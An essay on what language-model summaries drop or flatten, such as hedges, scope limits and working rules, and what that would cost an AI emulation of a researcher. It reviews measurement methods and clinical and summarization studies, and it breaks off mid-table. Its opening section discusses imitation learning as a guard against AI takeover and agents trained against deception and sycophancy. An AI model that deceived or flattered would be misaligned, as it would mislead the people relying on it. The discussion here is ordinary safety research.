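# What language-model summarizers leave out or flatten, and what that would cost an emulated researcher

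## Where summaries enter the work of an emulated researcher

An emulated researcher is an AI system meant to reason and answer as one particular human researcher would. Its builders usually start with a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. They then give it a record of the person, such as papers, notes and interviews. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these systems from personalized assistants, which are tools that adapt to their users' preferences, whereas an emulation replicates the person's own voice and reasoning.

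Modest versions of an emulated researcher already exist. *DeepConnect* (2026), a system for finding collaborators in other disciplines, lets a scientist rehearse a first conversation with a simulation of the person they hope to approach. *MirrorMind* (2025) simulates individual scientists and includes a test on 200 real authors, each represented by 30 to 60 publications. In one task, the model is given an author's recent papers and must pick, from ten candidates, the paper the author wrote next.

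In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, the case for emulation is mostly about safety. People can predict how a known colleague would go about a task better than how a very capable AI system would, and an emulation that stays close to the colleague inherits some of that predictability. In *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers*, johnswentworth gives the simple form of the argument, that simulated researchers would do no worse than the real ones would have done and could work faster. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, made "staying close" precise for an idealized learner. Their imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action the human might take, and uses the leftover probability to stop and ask the human. They proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the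 human acting throughout, its probability under the imitator has an upper bound, while requests for help quickly become rare. The theorem does not cover a language model with a description of someone in its instructions, but it shows what emulation is meant to achieve. In 2025 Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, extended the case to advanced imitators in general, arguing that a system that seized control of humanity would be a very bad imitation of anyone. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, itself a proposal to learn an emulation of one person and run it faster, disputes that large neural networks trained to imitate are safe by default.

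The main doubt is whether an imitation can do new research at all. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) finds no reason to expect a model trained purely to imitate people to become more capable than those people. That alone might be tolerable, since a thousand fast copies of a human-level researcher could still get a lot done, as *Preparing for AI assisted alignment research* points out. A harder problem, raised by johnswentworth, is that people want an emulation for the ideas its original has not had yet, and those lie far outside the writings the model learned from. Predicting what a researcher's next paper would look like is also different from simulating the researcher at work. The doubt is strongest for requests for a decade of future progress and weaker for a request to criticize next week's experiment, and johnswentworth also recommends starting with the near future. *Scalable agent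 alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already given imitators a similarly limited role, as research assistants who might help with other alignment work.

AI agents already do alignment research without emulating anyone. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* on such agents, which spend up to 48 hours inventing training methods against failures such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures for which experienced humans had submitted ideas, although the humans could not revise their ideas. Starting the agents from a human's idea made no difference to the results. An emulation therefore has little to add where a benchmark can score the work. Its appeal is in decisions that no benchmark scores, such as whether a result means what it seems to mean, because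 there it helps to know whose judgment one is getting.

### Why a long run needs summaries

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, compares it to working memory. The window has to hold the instructions, the conversation, any documents and the answer in progress. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current Claude models have room for a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.

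Few conversations get that long, but agents easily do. An agent is a model working in a loop. The software around it, called the scaffold, sends the model some text, carries out whatever action the model requests (opening a file, running an experiment), and adds the result to the text for the next call. Once the text outgrows the window, the scaffold has to replace the earlier context with something shorter, usually a summary written by the model itself. Engineers call this compaction. Many scaffolds compact before they need to, partly because models reason less well over very long inputs.

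The full history generally survives on disk, but scaffolds build each new summary on top of the last one because summarizing the whole history again would be slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) calculates that writing a 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 with Claude Fable 5 and take about 26 minutes, for every query. Once a compaction drops something, the model doesn't see it again that session unless a note on file brings it back.

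Tirmazi and colleagues' formal model also places compaction before the query, so the summarizer cannot use the query to decide what to keep. For an emulated researcher, the query might be "do you believe this result?", and the summarizer may have dropped the remark that would have settled it because it looked like small talk.

### Profile, compaction and memory notes

Summarizing can begin before the run starts. Someone, often a model, reads the researcher's papers and interviews and writes a profile, a short description that the emulation receives as instructions. *DeepConnect* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.1 only a name, a list of research domains and the abstracts of the person's publications. An abstract is already a summary, written to present a finding, and it seldom has room for the approaches the author abandoned or the kinds of evidence the author distrusts. A designer can skip summarizing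 at this stage if the material is small. Wellyanto and colleagues mention an earlier system that gave the model two hours of interview transcripts without summarizing them. A career's worth of papers is harder to fit. Forty papers of 15,000 tokens each would take up 600,000 tokens, more than half of a million-token window, before the emulation had done any work.

Compaction happens during the run. In the version that Anthropic describes for its chat application, when the next message might overflow the context window, the software holds it back and asks the model to summarize everything that has happened so far. The summary then replaces the conversation, and the waiting message follows it. What the summary keeps depends heavily on the wording of the request. The default prompt in an evaluation tool from UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, asks for the task overview, the current state,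 important discoveries, next steps and context to preserve. These headings cover the project, and none is specifically for working rules. A rule such as "rerun it with a new random seed before you believe it" therefore survives only if the model counts it as context to preserve. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, warns that repeated summaries tend to lose rare but important instructions like this.

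Developers have some control over this. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes how to keep the latest turns word for word and how to replace the default prompt when the summary drops something that a later turn needs. OpenAI's compaction service returns an encrypted item that humans are not supposed to read, so one would have to question the model afterwards to find omissions. Where the profile is stored also matters. Scaffolds normally put the system prompt, a fixed block of instructions, at the head of every call, so a profile stored there should come through compaction intact. A profile pasted into the conversation lacks that protection, as does a correction that the real researcher typed halfway through the run.

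Models write memory notes for later sessions. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model keeps files in a directory, reads them before starting a task, and is told to assume that its context might vanish at any moment. Each agent that Chen and colleagues built starts every iteration in a fresh session, and the only continuity it has of its own is a file of what it has tried, with the scores. A commenter on johnswentworth's post had imagined an emulated researcher living like this, waking repeatedly at the same point in time with a written record of all previous work and no memory of having done it.

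*Prosaic Continual Learning* treats memory notes as functionally the same as compaction summaries. That is right for most purposes, but the two differ in how their content is selected. A compaction summary has to stand in for a whole conversation, while a note contains only what the model selected to record. Notes also tend to turn events into rules. In Du's example, a user corrects the date format on three separate days, and the note records only that the user "prefers DD/MM/YYYY". The details of those three days don't matter. But if a researcher rejected three results for three different reasons, the note "is skeptical of weak evidence" would be fair and yet fit almost any scientist.

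### A person in the prompt, a person in the weights

How much harm a summary can do depends on where the emulation stores information about the person. Most simulations of individuals leave the model's weights unchanged. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold the information the model can use without looking anything up. These simulations instead put information about the person in the prompt, the text that accompanies each request. Some add retrieval, a search that fetches relevant passages from the person's record. These systems represent the person entirely as text. If a summary leaves a conviction out of the person's profile and no other text restores it, the emulation lacks that conviction and falls back on the model default, which is the answer the underlying model would give without any information about the person.

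The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the person's own writing so that information about the person is stored in the weights. Summaries made during the run can't change the weights, but if the trainer fine-tuned on summaries, whatever those summaries lost would be missing from the start. Wellyanto and colleagues compare two studies with different findings about which method captures a person better. In IMPersona, fine-tuning worked better than prompting. In the Individual Turing Test, fine-tuning was better at everyday chat style, while methods based on retrieval and memory were better at personal opinions and preferences. A researcher's opinions presumably matter more to alignment work than their chat style, so even a fine-tuned emulation may well need some information about the person supplied as text.

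An emulated researcher will have to keep whatever it learns on the job as text. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that a language model can imitate "Joe today", and even Joe after a month of introductory category theory, but not the process by which Joe grows, because the model's weights stay frozen while it runs. Some commenters replied that notes can substitute for changing the weights, since the model can work out a new concept, write an explanation, and read it at later steps. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given the textbooks. Every sentence in them connects one unfamiliar concept to another, and he expects the model would find its own notes just as unintelligible.

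Nobody has run that experiment. If Byrnes is right, summaries and notes can carry results, decisions and reminders made of ideas the model already has, and better summarizing will not get an emulation beyond that. If his critics are right, much of a researcher's development could be in the notes, and careless shortening would do much more harm. On either view, a fine-tuned emulation keeps its discoveries, its dead ends and the advice it got during the run in the text.

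### Four terms and the question

Suppose a researcher's notebook contains this entry: "I suspect the probe tracks truth in the one model we tried. Dana thinks it tracks sentence length. I won't write this up until we've ruled that out." (A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity.) The entry contains a hunch, a limit on its scope, a colleague's objection and a working rule.

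An *omission* is source content that is missing from the summary, as when a version leaves out Dana's objection. *Flattening* keeps the content but loses its strength, scope, attribution or manner. "The probe tracks truth in language models" flattens the entry by dropping "I suspect" and "the one model we tried". *Faithfulness* is whether the source supports what is in the summary. "The team ruled out sentence length" is unfaithful, because in the entry that is still to be done. *Coverage* is how much of the source's relevant content the summary contains. "The team tried a probe on one model" covers only about one point in four, but it is faithful, so someone checking only for errors would not notice the low coverage.

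Every summary omits something. If the omissions were random, the emulation would just be a bit forgetful, and a second summary of the same source would probably include what the first had missed. Systematic omissions drop the same kind of sentence every time, so a second summary from the same model is likely to miss it too. Some losses also matter more than others. An emulation that has lost the name of the model in the probe experiment knows less than its original, but it can look the name up. If it has lost the rule about writing up, it may announce the result, and then nobody can defend its conduct as what a known and trusted person would have done. We therefore need to know which omissions are systematic, and which of those would make the emulation someone else.

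## How to measure what a summary leaves out

To find out which omissions are systematic, one has to start from the source and check whether its contents appear in the summary. Faithfulness checks start from the summary instead. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), for example, the judge checks each summary sentence against the source and reports errors such as a wrong name or a fact from outside the source. If the summary leaves out Dana's objection to the probe, the judge has no sentence to check and does not report the omission.

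A coverage check begins with a list of what the source contains. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) keeps the two checks apart. GPT-4o labels each sentence of a summary as faithful or unfaithful, and in a separate task it receives a list of key facts and marks each one as included or not. To learn which kinds of content go missing, one also needs a label on each item, and a third verdict for content that survives in a weaker form. The procedure then has four steps:

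1. Split the source into items small enough to survive or disappear on their own. Do this before looking at any summary.
2. Label each item by kind, such as finding, hedge, limit on scope, dissenting view or working rule.
3. Have an LLM judge go down the list and mark each item as kept, altered or absent, quoting the words of the summary it relies on.
4. Work out the retention rate for each kind, meaning the share of its items still present, and compare the kinds in summaries of the same length.

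A loss is systematic if the summarizer drops one kind of item more often than the others across many sources.

### A five-line note

Here is a longer invented research note, again about a probe:

1. "I think, maybe 60%, that the probe reads a real feature."
2. "It transferred in 14 of 20 runs, on models under 10 billion parameters."
3. "The rest of the group calls this settled; I don't, because the control shared training data."
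4. "I don't believe a probe until it beats one trained on shuffled labels."
5. "Hmm, no, go back. What would I see if this were false?"

(Shuffling the labels leaves a probe with nothing real to learn, so its score shows how well a probe can do by luck or memorization.)

Suppose a model summarizes the note as "The probe may read a real feature and transferred in most runs." The source supports all of it. Someone who is 60% sure does think the probe *may* read a real feature, and 14 of 20 is most. A faithfulness check would give full marks. Going through the note item by item gives a different picture:

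| Line | Item | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The probe reads a real feature | finding | kept |
| 1 | The writer is about 60% sure | hedge | altered |
| 2 | The probe transferred | finding | kept |
| 2 | It did so in 14 of 20 runs | quantity | altered |
| 2 | The models had under 10 billion parameters | limit on scope | absent |
| 3 | The rest of the group calls it settled | majority view | absent |
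| 3 | The writer disagrees | dissent | absent |
| 3 | The control shared training data | reason | absent |
| 4 | A probe must first beat one trained on shuffled labels | working rule | absent |
| 5 | The writer stops and asks what they would see if it were false | reasoning habit | absent |

The summary keeps two of the ten items intact, both of them findings. That is a retention rate of 20%, or 40% if altered items count as present. An emulation with only this summary would know roughly what happened in the experiment, but it would have no reason to run the shuffled-label control, and it might well agree with the rest of the group that the matter is settled. The surviving hedge, "may", also conveys less than it seems to, since it would fit a researcher who was only 5% sure.

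The total depends on how finely you split the note. If line 3 counts as a single item, there are eight items, and the summary keeps 25% of them. A retention rate therefore means little on its own, and rates are safe to compare only when they are based on the same list of items.

Some items also matter more than others, and models don't agree on which. In a study of AI-written clinical notes, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two leading models grade the importance of the same details. Their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.66. *Beyond Precision* (2026), which weights facts by relevance and salience, finds that models capture the core facts more reliably than the full set. For an emulated researcher, it is hard to decide which facts are core. A grader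 with a general idea of importance would probably rank "Hmm, no, go back" lowest, so the rubric should come from the researcher or from someone who has worked with them.

### Equal lengths and many notes

A twelve-word summary can't hold ten items, so the low total is not a fault in itself. But the summarizer could have used the twelve words differently, for example: "Not settled yet: control shared training data. Must first beat shuffled-label probe." This version keeps the dissent and the reason for it, drops both findings, and reduces the working rule to a task for one probe. If a summarizer produces the first kind of summary for note after note, we can start to call the loss systematic.

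The summaries we compare have to be the same length, because a longer summary keeps more of everything. If we compared a 25-word summary with a 60-word one, most of the difference we measured would come from the extra 35 words. Models don't stick to the length they are given. *Not too long do read* (Lyu and Ke, 2025) collected one-sentence summaries that researchers had written of biomedical papers, then asked five open-weight models to summarize the same abstracts, telling them how many words the researcher had used. The researchers averaged 25 words. One model averaged 29, and the other four averaged between 43 and 153.

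A single note is also weak evidence. The note above contains one working rule, which the summary may have lost by chance. Items from the same note are not independent, because one badly written summary can lose them all. Fox and colleagues handled the same problem by treating each consultation as the unit when they calculated uncertainty. For a researcher's record, the unit would be the note, interview or transcript, so fifty notes with one rule each are much better evidence than one methods document with fifty rules.

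### Can a model notice what is missing?

The evidence suggests that models are surprisingly bad at identifying what a summary leaves out when given the summary and its source. Asking them would be much easier than making the list.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can spot omissions in about the easiest setting. They took poems, number sequences and code changes, deleted about a tenth of the lines, gave a model both versions and asked which lines were missing. Their score, F1, combines the share of missing lines the model found with the share of its answers that were right. Of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 71.2%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6% and GPT-4o 42.0%. No model scored above 40% on code changes. The two versions together averaged only about 5,000 tokens, so length was not the obstacle.

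Additions were far easier to spot. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems, three of the models scored about 99.5% at finding them. The same three had scored between 30% and 74% on deleted lines. The researchers suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models give weight to particular pieces of their input, because a deleted line leaves nothing to give weight to. Claude's score on code changes rose from 35.7% to 64.9% when they put a "missing line" marker in each gap, which supports this explanation. But the marker also shows the model where to look, so the improvement doesn't prove it.

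The models were from early 2025, and stronger ones have come out since. The task was also artificial, because a short program could solve it by comparing the two files. A summary rewords everything, so there are no matching lines to compare.

Fox and colleagues used newer models and a task closer to real summarizing. They checked clinical notes against the consultation transcripts and corrected them, then made a flawed copy of each note by either removing one fact or adding or altering something. Judges assessed both versions. Counting ties as half, a judge asked for a yes-or-no answer on faithfulness ranked the flawed copy below the clean one 87.5% of the time when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but 50.0% of the time, or chance, when it was an omission. Asking about completeness as well, scoring from 0 to 10 and combining eight answers raised the figure for omissions to only 63.4%.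 The faithfulness judge that the team runs in production scored 51.8% on omissions. Its prompt included the instruction that omissions are not errors, but deleting that line did not help.

The judges in this comparison answered without extended reasoning, to keep costs realistic. On a smaller set of notes held back for testing, letting one of them reason at length raised its score on omissions from 57.0% to 67.0%. Changing the task helped more: when one model listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and the judge then decided for each fact whether the note contained it, the score on the same set was 78.6%. A judge given a similar list but asked for one overall score reached only 63.4%, so most of the gain came from the separate verdicts. This is good evidence for listing the facts first and judging each one separately, as in the procedure above.

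It is far from a complete fix. In practice a judge sees one note with no clean copy beside it, so it can catch more omissions simply by flagging more notes. One judge flagged 67.7% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 50.9% of the clean ones. Among the methods that wrongly flagged no more than 10% of clean notes, the best was a single prompt that told the judge to list the facts and then check them. It found 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones. Averaging the verdicts made things worse, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly moves the average. Clean notes contained 95.3% of their listed facts on average, and flawed notes 92.9%. Flagging a note if any critical fact was absent worked better. A profile needs a similar rule, because losing the one sentence about shuffled labels would barely change its retention rate.

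A judge may also report omissions that aren't there. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models with 7 to 14 billion parameters reviewed lists of acceptable answers. When two answers were missing, the models recovered them only 10–15% of the time, yet they proposed about one addition per list even when the list was complete. A judge's report that something is missing is therefore weak evidence unless the judge can name the item and point to it in the source.

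*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes one fact in the source, keeps the summary the same, and measures how much the summary's probability under a language model drops, so it doesn't need a judge. In the five-line note, changing "14 of 20" to "4 of 20" should make "transferred in most runs" less probable, while changing "under 10 billion" to "under 70 billion" should make almost no difference because the summary doesn't mention size.

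A test of this method used 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where one summary contained a chosen fact and the other left it out. The facts included 24 qualifications and 24 reasons for decisions, which are close to what an emulated researcher needs. Given one summary that contained its fact and one that did not, the method correctly identified which was which 76–83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 64% for the best alternative tested. But rewording the source without changing its meaning also shifted the probabilities, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 59–62%. The method may be useful as a second check, particularly when the summary stays close to the source's wording, but it can't replace a judge.

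### Correcting for the judge's errors

Even with a good list, the judge will get some items wrong, and the raw retention rate will be off. If one knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, the error is easy to correct. *Sensitivity* is the share of surviving items that the judge marks as kept. *Specificity* is the share of lost items that it marks as lost. (One has to decide beforehand which side altered items fall on.) The judge's "kept" pile contains surviving items that it recognized and lost items that it credited by mistake:

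observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula comes from medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 marks 50% of items as kept, the true rate is (0.5 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. As a check, if a summary kept 300 of 700 items, this judge would correctly mark 270 of those as kept and wrongly mark 80 of the 400 lost items as kept, for a total of 350, or half.

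Raw survival rates tend to be too high when the true rate is low, and too low when it is high. With this judge, findings that survive 80% of the time would appear to survive 76% of the time, and working rules that survive 10% of the time would appear to survive 27%. The real gap of 70 points would look like 49, so the loss would seem less systematic than it is.

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people have to label some of the items themselves. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar, and checked it on 164 pairs. Its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. A judge with those error rates misses real matches more often than it credits false ones, so correcting for the errors would raise an observed 50% to about 56%. Judges are often much worse. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual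 LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, tested one large model as a judge of faithfulness in languages other than English. It averaged 70% on summaries and 77% on answers to questions when asked a single direct question, where 50% is chance. Asking many specific questions and combining the answers raised these to 75% and 82%.

Labelling takes time, but a small labelled sample leaves the true rate uncertain. If people label 100 surviving items and 100 lost ones, Lee and colleagues' formula for uncertainty puts the true rate in the example between about 0.35 and 0.50, however many more items the judge marks. The uncertainty grows quickly as the judge gets worse, because the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. For a judge barely better than chance, that number might be 0.1, so an error of two percentage points in the observed rate would become an error of twenty in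 the corrected rate.

Each kind of item needs its own set of human labels for calibrating the judge, even if that means testing fewer kinds, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how shared calibration can fail when comparing two models. On a set of biology questions, the judges graded one model's answers much more accurately than the other's, and a comparison with shared calibration confidently picked the wrong model as the more accurate. The same could happen with kinds of content. A judge that reliably detects a missing number may still accept "may" as a fair version of "maybe 60%". Suppose its specificity is 0.8 for findings but 0.6 for hedges, with a sensitivity of 0.9 for both. If it marks half of each as preserved, the true rates are 43% for findings and 20% for hedges.

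### What overall ratings hide

Another way is to ask people which summary they prefer. By that measure, summarizing can look like a solved problem. Pu and colleagues reported in 2023 that people preferred model summaries to human ones, and concluded that conventional research on summarization was no longer needed. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues had freelance writers produce new summaries of news stories, and raters found the models' summaries broadly comparable to the writers'.

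Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 on five collections: Chinese web novels, scientific papers rewritten as news, groups of news articles about the same event, recorded academic talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 sources, three raters scored one human summary and five model summaries, without knowing which was which, from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. They also ranked all six.

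The human summary beat each model in 66–90% of comparisons. It led on informativeness and faithfulness by 0.17 to 0.51 points, but GPT and Claude led on coherence by 0.13 to 0.25. When the five models acted as judges, they favoured the human summaries slightly more strongly than the people had, even excluding each model's verdicts on its own summaries. Software that split the summaries into separate claims and checked them against the source and the web also scored the human summaries higher, by 0.04 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the summaries of science papers were checked against the paper alone, the human ones scored lower than the models', because their writers had added background to help the reader. A researcher's profile should be checked against the source alone, since background that the researcher never mentioned isn't part of the record.

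Human writers also used a more varied vocabulary, built more deeply nested sentences and attached more modifiers to their nouns. The models kept closer to the order of the source and compressed it less. The human summaries were more informative despite being shorter. The missing modifiers are interesting because a limit on scope is often just a modifier, such as "small" in "small models", but Liu and colleagues did not check which modifiers the models left out.

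Human summaries kept their lead over the models' when the team varied the prompt and the randomness of the models' output. The models might have seen the human summaries in training, so 81 people wrote 120 new ones without AI help. The models trailed these by more than they had trailed the originals, on both informativeness and faithfulness, in all five collections. Asking the models to reread their drafts for errors and omitted claims hardly helped. People still preferred the human summary for informativeness 69% of the time, down from 71%. This fits the evidence that models are poor at detecting omissions. Source length mattered more. On the science papers, the gap in informativeness was 0.18 points for the shortest third and 0.54 for the longest. A researcher's record is longer than any of those papers, so the gap there could be larger.

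Liu and colleagues think earlier studies favoured the models because a single preference mixes fluency with content. Readers can judge fluency from the summary alone, but to notice an omission they have to remember the source. "The probe may read a real feature and transferred in most runs" is the more pleasant of the two twelve-word summaries, and a reader who had only skimmed the note wouldn't notice that it leaves out the working rule. Mixing fluency with content can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues' raters also preferred the human summaries overall. Having to score informativeness separately may have made them pay more attention to content. The studies also used different sources, models and human writers.

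Even separate ratings are too coarse for an emulated researcher. They show that the models lost more content than the human writers did, but not which kinds. A summary could get 3 out of 5 for informativeness because it left out either a parameter count or the rule about shuffled labels.

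## Checking whether hedges survive

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "possibly" or "I suspect". Some hedges give a degree of belief, such as "maybe 60%". Others describe the evidence. "The results suggest" implies data but no proof, and "according to Dana" marks a claim the writer is only passing on. A hedge can also keep an alternative open, as in "it could just be sentence length". Limits on scope, such as "in small models", need a separate check. An emulated researcher needs the information in hedges to choose its next step, such as running a control or building on the result.

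Doctors depend on hedges in the same way, since a "possible" pneumonia may call for another scan and a definite one for treatment. Much of the evidence on hedges therefore comes from clinical text, but the question is older than those studies. In *Aligning Uncertainty*, Kolagar and Zarcone (2024) had GPT-4 summarize news articles and personal blogs, and marked expressions of uncertainty in the sources and summaries with the same scheme to compare them.

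### Pair each hedge with its claim

Pairing each hedge in the source with the claim it modifies is better than just counting the hedges in the summary, because a "may" could have moved from one claim to another. The next step is to check whether the summary kept each claim and, if it did, whether it kept the claim's original strength.

Line 1 of the five-line note is "I think, maybe 60%, that the probe reads a real feature." If a summary mentions only that the probe transferred, the claim is gone and its strength no longer matters. "The probe reads a real feature" keeps the claim but makes it definite. "The probe may read a real feature", as in the earlier summary, keeps the claim but weakens it. "The probe probably reads a real feature" is closer, but it would also fit someone who was 90% sure, so only a version with the number preserves both the claim and its strength.

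A list of hedge words will find most hedges in formal prose but miss informal ones like "I don't buy it yet". *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model list the hedges in a sentence, with examples as loose as "sounds familiar" and "is what comes to mind". That prompt would be good enough for the first step.

The judge should see both versions together when it answers the question about strength. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested judges on scientific sentences whose certainty they had changed. When GPT-5.4-nano scored each sentence separately, the typical difference between its scores for the original and altered versions was about zero. When it compared the two side by side, it got the direction right for 52 of 100 weakened sentences and 69 of 100 strengthened ones. The larger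 GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning before it answered, got 99 and 91 right. In the main study, the researchers also hid which text was the original, asked in both orders, and counted contradictory answers as no difference.

People will still disagree about small differences in confidence. When people made the same comparisons for Belem and colleagues, their agreement was only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. In examples from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated the confidence of "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" from 45 to 65 out of 100. They rated an unhedged statement 70 to 85, and one that began "I'm positive" 85 to 95. If the researcher gave their confidence as a number, the summary should include that number, because it is much easier to check.

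### Three models on clinical notes

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, asked the two questions on a large scale. They collected 1,200 clinical documents: sections of discharge summaries and radiology reports, and whole pathology reports. Software searched these for about 90 cue phrases and paired each one with the medical concept it modified, which produced 9,184 pairs. The researchers chose fixed rules for this step because they didn't want a language model to write the answer key for a test of language models. Each pair has one of five levels:

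1. absent ("no evidence of")
2. probable ("likely")
3. possible ("may represent")
4. undetermined ("unclear")
5. mentioned only as something to check ("rule out")

Three models then wrote short summaries for the clinician taking over the patient's care and plain-language rewrites for the patient. Each task had a plain prompt and a guarded one. The guarded prompt told the model to use only information from the source and added, "Do not convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements."

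| Model | Task | Prompt | Claim kept | Level kept, among kept claims | Made definite, among kept claims | Claim and level both kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | summary | plain | 55% | 43% | 42% | 24% |
| | | guarded | 68% | 63% | 25% | 42% |
| | rewrite | plain | 33% | 34% | 45% | 11% |
| | | guarded | 37% | 43% | 40% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | summary | plain | 50% | 46% | 38% | 23% |
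| | | guarded | 62% | 63% | 24% | 39% |
| | rewrite | plain | 47% | 39% | 43% | 18% |
| | | guarded | 48% | 46% | 37% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b | summary | plain | 53% | 44% | 38% | 24% |
| | | guarded | 59% | 56% | 29% | 33% |
| | rewrite | plain | 48% | 38% | 43% | 18% |
| | | guarded | 51% | 48% | 34% | 24% |

The last column is the product of the claim and level columns. For Claude Haiku 4.5's summaries with the plain prompt, 0.55 × 0.43 is about 0.24, so out of 100 pairs, 45 disappear, 24 come through intact, and about 23 become definite statements. (About 4 of the remaining 8 change strength in some other way, and the published rates don't cover the other 4.) A reader would see almost as many falsely definite claims as correctly hedged ones. With the guarded prompt, 0.68 × 0.63 is about 0.42, so 42 pairs come through intact and about 17 become definite.

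When the models changed a claim's strength, they nearly always made it definite. Only 1–2% of the claims they kept became less certain.

A standard similarity score would have missed nearly all of this. Du and colleagues also calculated BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts word by word, and every condition scored between 82% and 86.5%. Claude's plain rewrites scored 82.0% with 11% of pairs intact, while the plain summaries from gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3% with 24% intact.

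The individual percentages are rough. Two authors checked 891 pairs by hand and found 82% of them correct, so some of the apparent losses are probably mistakes in the list. About 35% of the pairs are firm denials, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", rather than hedges. A clinician may be glad to have a summary skip those, but Du and colleagues don't report the results for each level separately or explain how they detected the level in the models' output. If a rewrite for patients replaced "pulmonary embolism" with "a blood clot in the lung", the software would count the claim as lost unless its medical dictionary linked the two phrases. The comparison between prompts is more reliable than any single figure, since the same errors affect both sides.

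### Conversational hedges go first

Unlike clinical notes, much of a researcher's record is informal. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) used a small, older model, Qwen2 7B, to summarize transcripts of 74 long Japanese health videos. They counted formal hedges, such as "it is considered that" and "not necessarily", separately from conversational ones, such as "I feel that", "I wonder" and "kind of".

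Conversational hedges fell from about 4.6 per 100 words in the source text to 0.9 in the summaries. Formal hedges became more frequent per 100 words, but at about 0.5 they were far too few to make up for the loss. Words that express certainty also became rarer, so the summaries did not simply sound more certain.

Wake and colleagues counted words without matching them to claims, so we can't tell from their figures whether a claim lost its hedge or the whole hedged claim was dropped. Some of the missing words were surely filler, since people say "kind of" out of habit. Still, the summaries lost something a reader needed. A model that had to identify misleading videos missed 1 of 64 with the full transcripts and 32 of 64 with the summaries. Missing hedges can't fully explain the difference, because the summaries also had less emotional language and more institutional and technical terms.

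The difference between the two kinds of hedge matters for notes and interviews. Researchers write "these results suggest" in papers partly because reviewers expect it, so the phrase may reveal little about how sure they are. In a notebook or an interview they are more likely to say "I think, maybe 60%" or "I don't really buy this", which is much better evidence of what they believe. If summarizers drop conversational hedges as noise, a profile written from interviews could sound as cautious as a journal article while omitting the researcher's own doubts. One study of a small model in Japanese can't establish that this happens generally, but anyone with an interview and the profile made from it can check by counting both kinds of hedge in each.

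Copying sentences word for word avoids this problem. When Wake and colleagues had a model extract health-related sentences this way, the hedge rates did not change significantly. But in a check of eight videos, the model had extracted only 23% of the sentences it should have.

### Stronger models, and hedges that models add

The models in these two studies were small or old, and better ones may have fixed the problem. Belem and colleagues tested some of the stronger models of 2026, but on rewriting single sentences rather than summarizing. One task was to rewrite a finding from a scientific paper as a New York Times journalist would, and the other was to paraphrase a sentence from a radiology report. The table gives the share of rewritten sentences that were more certain or less certain than the source.

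| Model | Science news: more certain | Science news: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

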